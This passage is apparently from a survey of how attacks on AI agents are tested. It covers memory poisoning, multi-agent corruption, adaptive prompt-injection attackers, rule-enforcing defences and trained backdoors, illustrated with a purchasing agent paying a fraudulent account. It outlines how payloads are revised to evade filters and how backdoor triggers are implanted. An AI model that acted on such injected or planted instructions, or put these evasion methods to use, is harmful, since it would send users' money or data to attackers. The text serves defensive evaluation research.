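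All five systems used the same model. Four of them stored the payload almost every time, and with those four, the agent acted on the payload at almost the same rate once it was retrieved. The difference between Graphiti's 7.8% and A-MEM's 21.0% therefore comes almost entirely from how often each system retrieved the payload. In one banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, Graphiti had stored the payload word for word, but its search returned only short facts that omitted it. A company could change its risk nearly threefold by changing its memory software while keeping the same model.

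Of the last two columns, the share of runs is more useful to a company worried about any breach, and the share of tasks is more useful to one worried about total losses. Each run had 7.6 later tasks on average. The published rates imply that an affected run had about 7 affected tasks with Letta, 3.5 with A-MEM and 2.4 with Graphiti. Letta keeps part of its memory in the agent's context permanently, which may be why an attack on it either failed or affected nearly every later task.

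Yang and colleagues then had a second model revise the payloads, using a description of each memory system and feedback from trial runs. The revised payloads affected more later tasks on all five systems. With Letta, the share of later tasks affected rose from 15.3% to 46.3%, mostly because the agent acted on 64.1% of retrievals instead of 23.6%. With Mem0, the share rose from 7.9% to 21.0%, while the success rate in the first session fell from 21.0% to 9.7%. Scoring only the first session would have made the revised attack on Mem0 look weaker than the original.

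These tests began with an empty memory, which favours the attacker. In another set of 31 sequences, Yang and colleagues first loaded the memory with about 50 sessions of ordinary conversation. This cut Letta's retrieval rate on those sequences from 55.7% to 7.9%, and the attack never succeeded in a later session. Memora still retrieved the payload in 44.2% of later tasks. The attack affected only 5.3% of those tasks, but at least one task in 45.2% of runs. A realistic test of the purchasing agent would therefore start with about as many notes as the real agent has.

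### Storing a record and acting on it

A success rate in this literature can also measure only whether the attacker's instruction was stored. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attacks, and tested it on the agent programs OpenClaw and HERMES, both running GPT-OSS-120B. Their "attack success rate" is the share of attacks that put the attacker's instruction into memory. Their "retrieval success rate" is the share of those stored instructions that affected the agent's behaviour in a later session. Yang and colleagues use "retrieval success rate" to mean how often the memory system returns the payload, whatever the agent then does.

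With MPBench's definitions, the two rates can be multiplied. The "both" columns below contain the products, which Dash and colleagues do not report.

| Attack | OpenClaw: stored | Acted on, if stored | Both | HERMES: stored | Acted on, if stored | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command to remember something | 18.3% | 44.2% | 8.1% | 42.7% | 86.3% | 36.8% |
| Command that waits for the user to say yes | 67.9% | 13.8% | 9.4% | 76.0% | 92.8% | 70.5% |
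| Claim repeated until a summary includes it | 45.1% | 11.3% | 5.1% | 85.2% | 69.9% | 59.5% |
| False fact | 8.3% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 42.1% | 27.2% |
| False record of a past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 3.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% | 26.0% |
| Harmful step in a saved procedure | n/a | n/a | n/a | 58.3% | 61.7% | 36.0% |

On OpenClaw, the command that waits for a yes gets into memory nearly four times as often as the direct command. Once stored, however, the direct command is much more likely to affect later behaviour, so the two attacks are almost equally dangerous. Choosing defences by storage rate alone would therefore give priority to the wrong one.

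HERMES did worse than OpenClaw on every attack. It saves notes more readily, and it loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, so the agent sees a poisoned note without looking for it. OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent calls a search tool. Dash and colleagues conclude that the features that help an agent learn from experience also make it easier to poison. The comparison supports this, though it covers only two programs and one model.

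MPBench delivers its payloads in two ways. In the static cases, the tester puts the hostile text, labelled as external data, directly into the agent's context, so P(reads) is 1. In the dynamic cases, the agent receives something like a file path and has to open the file with a tool. Dash and colleagues say the delivery method does not affect the agent's behaviour, but readers can't check this because the main results combine the two kinds of case.

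There is some reason to doubt the claim. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, OpenClaw stored the planted rule 99.4% of the time from plain text, 67.2% from PDFs and 54.5% from images. They suggest that plain text goes straight into the context, while the agent usually has to open and parse the other formats with a tool, which makes it more likely to treat the content as untrusted. The formats also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of delivery. Still, the results suggest that testers should report static and dynamic cases separately. Dash and colleagues acknowledge that their cases involving email, Slack and web browsing skip the tool call that a real agent would make.

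They also tried four defences built for prompt injection. The best, PromptArmor, detected 84.4% of the attacks that left an obvious sign in the text, such as a command, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary information. Three of the four also had versions retrained or adapted for memory poisoning, but these were not much better overall. This is not surprising, because a false account number in a well-written supplier notice looks exactly like a true one.

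### False lessons from true records

An agent may also turn its experiences into general rules, and an attacker could influence that process without planting a false record. *MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of interfering with this process. The researchers wrote 1,016 cases, each with a clean and a poisoned version of the same situation. The table illustrates each method with the purchasing example and gives the range of success rates across six models in the paper's multiple-choice tests.

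| What the tester changes | Purchasing example | ASR across six models |
|---|---|---|
| The stored content itself | A false rule goes straight into the store | 20.4–90.6% |
| The evidence | Made-up records replace some of the real payment history | 19.1–78.5% |
| The scope | True records make a rule for one supplier look like a rule for all | 46.9–71.3% |
| The selection | The agent keeps only the cases in which skipping a check did no harm | 52.4–84.3% |
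| The order | The agent processes the same true cases in a misleading sequence | 37.1–95.1% |

Pan and colleagues counted only questions that the agent answered correctly both without memory and with the clean memory, so a wrong answer after poisoning is probably due to the poisoned memory rather than a lack of ability. Each model is therefore scored on a different set of questions, and the figures can't be used to rank the models. Pan and colleagues also warn against using the figures to rank the five kinds of interference.

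With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the agent kept to the correct behaviour on 42.1% of questions when it processed its experiences in the order chosen to mislead it, and on 77.5% when it processed the same experiences in random orders. Even random orders therefore spoiled more than a fifth of the answers that had been correct with the clean memory. This suggests that the test partly detects a fragile way of forming memories, which would cause errors without any attacker.

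It is less clear who could carry out these attacks. A supplier decides when to send its invoices, so it may have some influence over the order of the agent's experiences, but it can't normally choose which ones the agent keeps. Pan and colleagues say they measure susceptibility under controlled conditions, not an attacker's costs or chance of success against a deployed agent. They show what happens if an attacker can shape what the agent stores, but don't establish how often an attacker can do this.

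Of the five defences tested on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a keyword filter had no effect, as one would expect when the records contain nothing suspicious. The most effective, A-MemGuard, reduced the success rate of misleading orders from 56.8% to 21.4%, but attacks through selection still succeeded about 70% of the time.

### Memory injection against prompt injection

In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues compared attacks through memory with attacks through tool outputs. They began with a working attack on ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency. ElizaOS stores conversations from all its users and platforms in one shared memory. The attacker posted a message on Discord that contained an invented conversation followed by a harmless question. The agent answered the question and saved the whole message. When another user later asked the agent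 on X to transfer some currency on a test network, the agent sent it to the attacker's account.

This attack went through all four steps, but it was a demonstration and gave no success rate. To measure success rates, Patlan and colleagues built CrAIBench, an extension of AgentDojo with 166 tasks and 685 attacks. The tasks cover basic blockchain operations, trading, and digital collectibles combined with voting in online organisations. A typical attack changes the recipient of a transfer or the way the agent votes.

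To test prompt injection, they turned the memory off and planted the attacker's text in the data the agent handles. To test memory injection, they turned those injection points off and added the same core text to the prompt, presented as a summary of past plans and actions retrieved for the current task. On the multi-step tasks, memory injection succeeded more often than prompt injection with all four models tested. With Claude Sonnet 3.7, the strongest of the four, prompt injection almost never succeeded, while memory injection succeeded 55.1% of the time. These models are now old, so the gap between the two attacks matters more than their exact success rates.

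Patlan and colleagues conclude that memory injection is significantly more powerful than prompt injection. Their experiment supports this only for the last of the four steps, because the tester placed the false memory in the prompt as if it had already been retrieved. If an agent acts on 55% of retrieved false memories, but the attacker gets a record stored and retrieved only 10% of the time, the attack succeeds in 5.5% of tasks. The prompt injections also used AgentDojo's most successful wrapper, an urgent message that named the user and the model, while the memories had a neutral introduction. The models may therefore have resisted the urgent wording rather than trusted the memory. Settling this would require testing the neutral wording in both places.

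Patlan and colleagues also tested several defences. System prompts that warned the agent about harmful instructions, or told it to ask the user before any transaction, greatly reduced prompt injection but were much less effective against memory injection, especially when the false memories were subtle. PromptGuard 2, the best of three detectors, missed about half of the malicious memories. The researchers suggest that this is because the detectors look for commands, while these memories describe instructions that the agent has supposedly already accepted.

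Fine-tuning worked much better. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct was trained on 2,199 blockchain requests with memory attacks added and 3,000 ordinary requests, along with short examples of the reasoning that leads to the right action. It was then tested on 31 single-step tasks with 121 memory attacks.

| Version of the model | ASR | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
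| Original | 85.1% | 44.6% | 83.9% |
| Original with a defensive prompt | 55.4% | 19.0% | 83.9% |
| Fine-tuned | 1.7% | 85.1% | 87.1% |

The defensive prompt stopped about a third of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but it more than halved the share of tasks the agent completed under attack. The fine-tuned model resisted almost every attack and still completed its tasks. When Patlan and colleagues left the reasoning examples out of the training data, about 8.3% of attacks succeeded.

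The 1.7% is two successes in 121 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.5% to 6%, but many of them share a task, so the real uncertainty is larger. The model was also trained on the same general kind of attack used in the test, and no attacker adapted the text to the new model. Patlan and colleagues expect the method to work in other fields and against prompt injection, but they did not test this. Their result is good evidence that training can teach a small model to ignore a familiar kind of false memory on simple tasks, but it doesn't show how the purchasing agent would handle a subtle false note in the middle of a long job.

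### Corrupting another agent

A corrupted agent can affect others through a shared memory like ElizaOS's or, more directly, by sending them messages. Suppose the company splits its purchasing among several agents, with one reading invoices and another preparing payments. The payment agent never sees the invoice and relies on the invoice agent's message about it. A tester can make that message false in three ways.

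| Set-up | What the tester changes | Attacker it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Crafted message from outside | A document that hijacks the invoice agent, or a message sent straight to the payment agent | A supplier |
| Malicious system prompt | The invoice agent's standing instructions | Someone who can edit the company's configuration |
| Altered weights | The model that runs the invoice agent | A dishonest provider of weights or training data |

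For the payment agent, whose own weights stay the same, all three are environment manipulation.

*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses the malicious system prompt. Its benchmark has teams of four agents working in education, law, finance, healthcare and news, with 300 attacks and 100 harmless tasks. Three of the six attack types come from outside the team: hostile instructions in the user's request, hostile instructions in the data the agents read, and a false claim that a request comes from someone in authority. The other three come from agents within the team: a "Byzantine" agent produces wrong or nonsensical output, colluding agents work together towards the attacker's goal, and contradicting agents give conflicting information to disrupt the task.

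To create this kind of internal agent, Kavathekar and colleagues add malicious instructions δ to its system prompt p, so that it runs on p + δ, and leave the other agents' prompts unchanged. This takes little work and can be done with any hosted model. It also lets them specify exactly what the agent should try to do.

In tests with contradicting agents, an unfinished task can count as a successful attack. As with AgentDojo, the attack success rate means little without a run of the same task with no attack. The harmless tasks give only a general idea of how capable a team is.

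Kavathekar and colleagues also vary how messages travel between agents. In one layout, a central agent makes a plan, assigns each step and tracks progress. In another, the agents take turns in a fixed order. In the last, each agent chooses which one takes over next. If the purchasing team had a central agent, that agent could notice that the account number in a message differed from the one on file, but it could also pass the false number on to everyone. With a fixed order, the payment agent might receive the number unchecked. If each agent chose the next, a corrupted agent might be able to bypass the one that checks account numbers.

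But the layouts differ in more than their message routes, since only the central agent plans the work and tracks its progress. To measure the effect of the routes alone, a tester would have to keep the agents' prompts and planning the same and change only which agents can send messages to which others.

### Whether a prompted agent can stand in for a hijacked one

A prompted agent has its malicious role written into its instructions from the start. If the supplier's own sales agent negotiates with the company's purchasing agent, the company should test against a prompted agent. The supplier can write the sales agent's system prompt, so nothing needs simulating.

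It is much less clear that a prompted agent behaves like a company agent that has been hijacked by an invoice. The hijacked agent still has its original instructions and the user's task in its context, and it may pass on a wrong account number because the invoice makes the number look legitimate. The prompted agent has an explicit instruction to do harm, which a model with safety training may refuse. The test would then record a failed attack, although the same model might have passed on the wrong number if it had come from an invoice.

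The prompted version could also err in the opposite direction and make the attack look much more reliable than it is. A prompted agent's instructions stay in its context throughout the task, and colluding agents are instructed to cooperate with each other. In an actual attack, the agent may never open the document, or may drop the attacker's goal and go back to its work.

A company that inspects its agents' prompts would find the malicious instructions in a prompted agent but not the backdoor in a retrained one. The retraining may also have removed the agent's tendency to refuse.

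The prompted agent is most useful for testing the agent that *receives* its messages. If m is a message from the invoice agent to the payment agent, then

P(harm) = Σ P(m | invoice agent) × P(harm | m),

where the sum covers all the messages that the invoice agent might send. The payment agent sees only the text. If everything else in its context is the same, it responds to a given message in the same way whether the sender was prompted, hijacked or retrained. P(harm | m) therefore carries over from one set-up to another. The probability that the invoice agent sends that message does not, and in a longer exchange the difference affects every reply.

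TAMAS does not measure how large this difference is. All of its internal attacks work through system prompts, and none involves retrained agents. It also includes hostile instructions in the data that agents read, but the success rates can't be compared fairly because an attack meant to trigger a particular tool has a different goal from one meant to produce nonsense or contradictions. MemoryDojo, MPBench, MemForm and CrAIBench test poisoned memory but do not address this difference.

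A direct comparison would use one model, one team of agents and one goal, such as getting a false account number into a payment. The tester would corrupt the invoice agent by system prompt in some runs, by a hostile invoice in others, and by fine-tuning in the rest. The tester would need to count refusals separately, because a refusal by the prompted agent is little evidence of how the other two would behave. The tester could then replay the messages from all the runs to an unmodified payment agent. If the prompted agent's messages caused about as many false payments as the others, the system prompt, the simplest of the three methods, would be a reasonable substitute for the other two in studying how the payment agent responds. The company would still need the hostile invoices to find out how often a supplier can corrupt the invoice agent.

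## Attackers that adapt to the agent under test

A supplier whose hostile invoice fails can reword it and try again. Many of the tests described so far leave this out, because the tester writes the payloads in advance, runs each one, and reports how many worked.

### What fixed payloads miss

Let ASR(x) be the success rate of payload x against one agent, and let X be the set of all payloads that a particular attacker could write. The attacker wants the payload that succeeds most often, so the agent's vulnerability to this attacker is the maximum of ASR(x) over X. A tester with a fixed set F, drawn from X, learns at most the maximum over F, which can't exceed the maximum over X. Benchmarks usually report the average over F, which can be lower still. Leaving aside sampling error, a fixed set therefore gives a lower bound on how often this attacker can get the agent to obey hostile text that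 it reads.

The bound can be very loose when a defence recognises the payloads in F. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested PIGuard, a filter that deletes sentences resembling injected instructions from tool outputs. AgentDojo's standard payload never succeeded against GPT-4o-mini behind this filter, but after an automated attacker rewrote the payloads, they succeeded 28.0% of the time.

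One of their banking runs resembles the purchasing example. The user asked the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. PIGuard cut nearly all of the standard payload, which addressed the AI directly and gave it orders. The rewritten payload looked like part of the bill and contained no sentence that read as an order. PIGuard let it through, and the agent paid the attacker.

A low attack success rate on fixed payloads may also not be caused by the defence. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the standard payload succeeded only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so any filter added to that model would look highly effective.

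### Propose, run, score, revise

In an adaptive test, the attacker proposes a payload, the tester runs the agent on it and scores the result, and the attacker uses the score to revise the payload. This loop repeats until an attack works well enough or the attacker reaches the limit on attempts. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop of this kind as the structure shared by attacks that use gradient methods, reinforcement learning, automated search and human testers.

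In the version by Ma and colleagues, a language model sees a ranking of earlier payloads, works out why some did better than others, guesses what kind of defence is present, and writes one new payload. The tester puts it where the attacker can write and runs the agent on a set C of user requests that lead the agent to read that place. The score is

S(x) = Σ 1[the agent carries out the attacker's goal in case c],

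where the sum runs over the cases c in C. The attacker doesn't see the user's requests, the agent's replies or the defence. It sees only how many times it succeeded, which a dishonest supplier could learn by counting payments.

The loop's success rate depends on how many revisions it is allowed. Against PIGuard, the rate reached 26.0% after two revisions, 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve. In the travel suite, most of the successes came between the sixth and twelfth revisions, so a tester who stopped at six would have thought those tasks much safer than they were. Six revisions also take more than six runs, because the tester tries each payload on several requests.

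Even an adaptive attacker's score is a lower bound, since a better attacker might succeed more often. In a few of Ma and colleagues' experiments, the rewritten payloads did worse than the standard one, partly because every new payload had to differ from those the search started with. A real attacker would use the standard payload in those cases, so a tester should report whichever score is higher.

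A search can also overstate how well an attack works. If the tester keeps the best of many payloads and reports its score on the tasks used to choose it, part of that score is luck. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US government centre then called the AI Safety Institute, avoided this by developing attacks on some of AgentDojo's office tasks and measuring them on others. Against the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, although they were developed only on office tasks. The model is long out of date, but the experiment shows how far a fixed benchmark can understate the vulnerability of a model that resists familiar attacks.

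Nasr and colleagues later did the same for defences. They attacked twelve, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The twelve included spotlighting and repeating the user's request. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against these two as rarely as 1% of the time, while an automated search succeeded more than 95% of the time. In a competition with over 500 participants, people found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on repeating the user's request.

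This is strong evidence that those defences can be broken, but weaker evidence that a supplier would manage to break them, because Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker a lot of computing power and did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break. Some of the twelve defences protect chatbots against their own users, which is a different problem from protecting an agent against a hostile invoice.

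### Many attempts against one agent

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

An attack that works 2% of the time would then have a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in 25 attempts, and an 87% chance in 100.

Real attack attempts are not independent of one another. CAISI repeated attacks with five goals 25 times each. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where the attacker was an automated system called Shade. The table compares both sets of results with the formula.

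| Agent's model | Success in one attempt | Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 25 | Over 99.9% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63.0% |

The formula overestimates because p is an average over cases that differ. Suppose that attacks succeed 71% of the time for each of four goals and never for a fifth. The average success rate is 57% for one attempt, but it can't exceed 80% however many attempts are made. In general, if case i has its own success rate pᵢ, the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ is at most what the formula gives for the average pᵢ, and the gap can become large as n grows. A company therefore has to run repeated attempts to measure its exposure to a persistent supplier, because it can't calculate that exposure from a single-attempt score.

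An attacker that studies its failures may do better on the tenth attempt than on the first. Jain, Hartmann and Li's benchmark *Adaptive Adversaries*, presented at the ICML 2026 conference, had language models attack other models for 15 rounds in 21 scenarios. The attacker saw the defender's earlier responses, but the defender had no memory of earlier rounds. Attacks succeeded 0–1% of the time in the first round and 8.3–19.0% of the time over all 15 rounds.

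These figures don't show how much of the increase came from adapting. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who learned nothing would still succeed at least once in 15 attempts 14% of the time. A control in which the attacker gets 15 attempts but never sees the responses would separate the effect of adapting from that of repeated attempts. Either way, the 15-round figure is more relevant to a company worried about any breach.

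Jain and colleagues also found that pooling three attacking models uncovered up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one found alone. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall failure rates, at 8.3% and 11.1%, but in one scenario Opus failed 60% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 7%. Those two rates come from few runs, so their 95% confidence intervals are wide (36–80% and 1–30%), but they don't overlap.

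### A public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and, in most scenarios, keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply.

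The denominator of the 0.5% rate includes every failed experiment, so the rate understates a determined attacker's chance of eventually getting through. Participants eventually broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5, or 324 per scenario if spread evenly. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, they would have broken the model in about 30 scenarios. They broke it in 13, which suggests that its weaknesses were concentrated in certain scenarios, although participants may also have concentrated their attempts.

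Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts for every model, so there was no sign that participants were running out of attacks. But some of this growth came from reused attacks, because the organisers removed only exact duplicates. One family of nearly identical attacks, based on telling the model it was in a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

An agent's vulnerability within a single turn could be higher than the rates Dziemian and colleagues report, although they call those rates an upper bound. Their reason is that participants saw the whole conversation before writing the payload and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. These conditions helped the participants, but better attackers might have succeeded more often. The official rates also exclude attacks that caused the harmful action but weren't concealed. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in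 about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its official rate. Unconcealed attacks still matter because some attackers, such as a supplier who has already received the money, may not care what the agent tells the employee afterwards.

### Defences that restrict what the agent can do

PIGuard and spotlighting depend on recognising hostile text or getting the model to ignore it. Progent instead checks each tool call against a set of rules and blocks any call they don't allow. A language model writes these rules from the user's request and can update them during the task, but ordinary code enforces them. Progent can therefore block a forbidden payment even if an attacker persuades the agent to attempt it.

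Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent on three AgentDojo suites with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and repeated the experiment three times. They wrote an attack specifically against Progent. The attack tried to trick the model that writes Progent's rules by presenting the malicious action as a necessary step that someone had already authorised.

| Suite | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, attack written against it |
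|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent resisted the attack, but the test was mild because the attack used knowledge of the defence without revising its text after failures. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the attack's softer wording also made the agent less likely to obey, which would explain the drop in the Slack suite. An attacker who kept the better payload for each suite would average a 4.8% success rate, slightly above the standard attack. The office suite results don't show whether Progent works, because the attacks failed there even without it. The researchers work for a company that builds security tools on the same principle, and they describe the results as preliminary.

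Ma and colleagues provide better evidence, having run their full loop against Progent. On GPT-4o-mini, its attack success rate was 7.7%, compared with 28.0% against PIGuard. Progent's rules came from a different model during the search than in the final test, so a better-matched search might have done better. Still, two independent groups have attacked Progent with its design in mind or with feedback from the defended agent, and neither came near the rates that Nasr and colleagues reached against other defences.

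The protection reduces how many tasks agents complete, by an amount that depends heavily on the work. In the experiment by Narisetty and colleagues, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%. Ma and colleagues found that Progent lowered utility by at most 7 points on AgentDojo, but on a second benchmark with more open-ended tasks, both models they tested completed fewer than 7% of tasks with it.

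An attacker can still influence such a defence only through the model that writes its rules. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) tests a defence called CoDA, which fixes the rules before the agent reads any hostile text and enforces them as the model generates its output. In its developers' own tests, adaptive attacks never succeeded, regardless of the number of attempts. But when a language model chose the rules, attacks succeeded in around 10% of the banking scenarios.

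Even if the rules are enforced perfectly, an attacker can still misuse whatever they allow. The purchasing agent needs permission to make payments, and that permission alone won't stop a payment to the wrong account. The company would need a rule about where the account number may come from, such as its own supplier records, but that rule would also block payment to a legitimate supplier that had just changed banks.

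Ma and colleagues found a related pattern when they sorted user requests by how much of the task they left to outside content. With PIGuard protecting GPT-4o-mini, adaptive attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user specified the action and all its details, and 54.2% when the user told the agent to follow whatever instructions a document contained. The second figure comes from 13 successes in 24 cases, drawn from only four user tasks, so the exact rate means little. "Process this invoice" falls between the two because the employee chooses the action, but the document supplies the amount and perhaps the payee.

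### Attackers that learn

An attacker can also train a model to write payloads, as in PISmith. This is still environment manipulation, because the tested agent's weights do not change.

*ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write the name and description of a malicious tool so that an agent will call the tool and hand over private context, such as the user's request or the list of installed tools. During training, the attacker uses its own copy of the agent instead of the victim's, and invents users and their conversations. In each round, the attack model writes several versions of the tool, and the attacker tries each on one of these users. A version earns a higher reward if the agent calls the tool and passes it data that closely matches the invented context. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the attack model to make high-scoring versions more likely.

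An attack that the purchasing company sees once may have failed many times elsewhere. A trained attacker's success rate "in one attempt" doesn't count the practice runs, so a useful report gives both the number of attempts on the attacker's own copy of the agent, which use computing time, and the number on the real agent, which someone might notice. Jia and colleagues report that their attack still worked well when the victim's context differed from the training examples or the agent ran on another model.

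Training an attacker isn't always the most efficient use of a limited number of runs. Ma and colleagues gave PISmith and another reinforcement-learning attacker the same number of runs as their six-revision search, and the search beat both against most of the defences. With the longer training their developers recommend, both trained attackers did better against nearly every defence, and PISmith did much better, but the search was still the strongest attack against eight defences. Ma and colleagues were testing their own method, and they used GPT-4o-mini, an old model.

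*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu et al., 2026) describes DTAP-RED, an attacking agent that learns without changing its weights. It records past successes and failures, draws on a library of more than 200 attack strategies, and runs its attacks in simulated versions of services such as Gmail and PayPal. After each attempt, a program checks whether the harm occurred in the simulated service. If it didn't, a second judge reads the record of the run and suggests what to change.

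DTAP-RED can change where it attacks as well as what it writes. If the agent never opens a hostile email, DTAP-RED may try a tool description instead. This helps find weaknesses, but it can change the attacker under study without the tester noticing, for example from a supplier who sends email to a publisher who writes tool descriptions. A company testing against attacks by suppliers would have to restrict the search to places that a supplier can write to.

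The published DTap scores come from attacks adapted to a single agent. Chen and colleagues let DTAP-RED revise each attack up to ten times against an agent running GPT-5.1, selected from the attacks that worked, and replayed them unchanged on eight other combinations of model and agent software. For attacks through third-party content, tools and skills (packaged instructions that an agent loads for a type of task), the attack success rate ranged from 17.7% for OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 to 55.7% for Google's agent kit with Gemini 3 Pro. An agent with a low rate has resisted attacks developed against GPT-5.1, but ten revisions aimed at the agent itself might give a quite different result. *APEX* (2026) compared defences more fairly by optimising a separate attack against each one, using feedback from the defended agent.

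### What a real attacker could do

Attempts on a live agent are rarely free. A supplier who sends one invoice a month gets twelve attempts a year, and each failure may alert someone. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and, if it fails, the company notices and blocks the supplier with probability d. If the supplier keeps trying until one of these things happens, the chance that it ever succeeds is

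p / (p + d − pd).

With p = 0.02 and d = 0.1, the attacker's overall chance of success is 17%. If nobody could detect the attempts, a hundred of them would give the attacker an 87% chance of at least one success. Logging and investigating failed attacks can therefore protect the company even if the agent gets no better at resisting them.

Knowledge of the defence has a less predictable effect. Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the whole design, as is standard in security research because secrets leak. Ma and colleagues assume only a general familiarity with the kinds of defence in use. When they also gave their attacker the reason each payload had failed and its scores from the PIGuard filter, the overall success rate of its attacks fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The attacking model had concentrated on getting past the filter and written payloads that were worse at persuading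 the agent. This result covers only one automated attacker, and a skilled person might have used the same information better.

An attacker with no access to the company's agent has to practise on a substitute, and the choice of substitute strongly affects whether the attack will work on the real agent. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from their competition on every model. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on the other models, while attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never succeeded on Opus 4.5. If the purchasing agent runs on a robust model, a tester who develops attacks on a cheap open one will probably miss attacks that would work. A supplier who practises on a model at least as robust as the company's could have an attack with a good chance of working on the first invoice.

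## Backdoors trained into an agent

A dishonest supplier can only change what a purchasing agent reads, but whoever provides the agent's training data or weights can change how it responds, for example by implanting a backdoor. Researchers study backdoors by putting their own into models.

### Implanting and measuring a backdoor

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, define a backdoored policy by its response to a trigger t. With c as the agent's context and θ′ as the weights after training,

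π_θ′(a | c) = π†(a | c) if c contains t, and π\*(a | c) otherwise,

where π\* is the normal policy and π† the harmful one. A real model only approximates this, because it may sometimes ignore the trigger or misbehave without it.

The researchers start with traces, which are records of an agent's observations and the action it took after each one. In some traces, they add the trigger to an observation and replace the next action with a harmful one. They fine-tune the model on a mixture of these altered traces and ordinary ones, then run the agent on new tasks with and without the trigger. Here, the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered tasks in which the agent takes the harmful action. The false activation rate is the share of trigger-free tasks in which it does so.

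A good test also includes a second model, fine-tuned only on clean traces. If the second model takes the "harmful" action too, the backdoor isn't the cause. This can happen when an agent without a backdoor might take the same action anyway, such as choosing one brand of shoe over another.

### Where the trigger can be

*BadAgent* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) uses two kinds of backdoor attack. In an active attack, the attacker types the trigger into a request to the agent. In a passive attack, the attacker leaves the trigger in the environment, for example on a web page or in a shop's product list. The passive attack matters more for the purchasing agent, because the employee who makes the requests is honest.

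In tests on operating-system tasks, web navigation and shopping, backdoored agents with 6 to 13 billion parameters took the harmful action at least 85% of the time when the trigger was present and never when it was absent.

However, Wang and colleagues used a lot of poisoned data. They state that they poisoned half of the training data, but a later table lists the same results for one model under a share of 100%. When they reduced the share to 20%, one fine-tuning method still gave an ASR of 100% on all three kinds of task, while the other gave between 35% and 91%. Few companies would get half their training data from one dishonest source, so these results are more relevant to a provider of finished weights, who controls all the training, than to a provider of data.

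In *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024) used only 50 poisoned traces to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to favour one brand when shopping. The attack success rate was 100% when the trigger was in the user's request and 78% when it was in the search results. In the search-results case, models trained only on clean data chose that brand 7–9% of the time, so the poisoned training accounts for about 70 percentage points. The 50 traces made up 2.6% of all the training data but 12.5% of the shopping data, so a poisoning rate is hard to interpret unless the paper says which total it uses.

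The choice of utility measure also mattered, because a company that counted only completed purchases would have thought the backdoored agent was better than the clean one. On shopping tasks with a trigger in the request, the backdoored agent completed 94%, compared with 86% for the clean one, but its average score for how well the purchase matched the request fell from 65 to 48.

Yang and colleagues also trained a backdoor that affects only the agent's intermediate steps. The trigger was a translation request, which the agent learned to handle with one particular tool while still returning a correct translation. The purchasing agent could make the right payment but first send the invoice through an attacker's currency converter. The company's records would look normal, so the tester would have to check the tool calls.

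### Poisoned traces

Boisvert and colleagues studied three points at which an attacker could insert a backdoor into an agent: the training traces, the environment where a developer collects those traces, and the base model. They used the benchmarks τ-Bench, where an agent calls tools to serve simulated customers of a shop or an airline, and WebArena, where it carries out tasks on working copies of websites.

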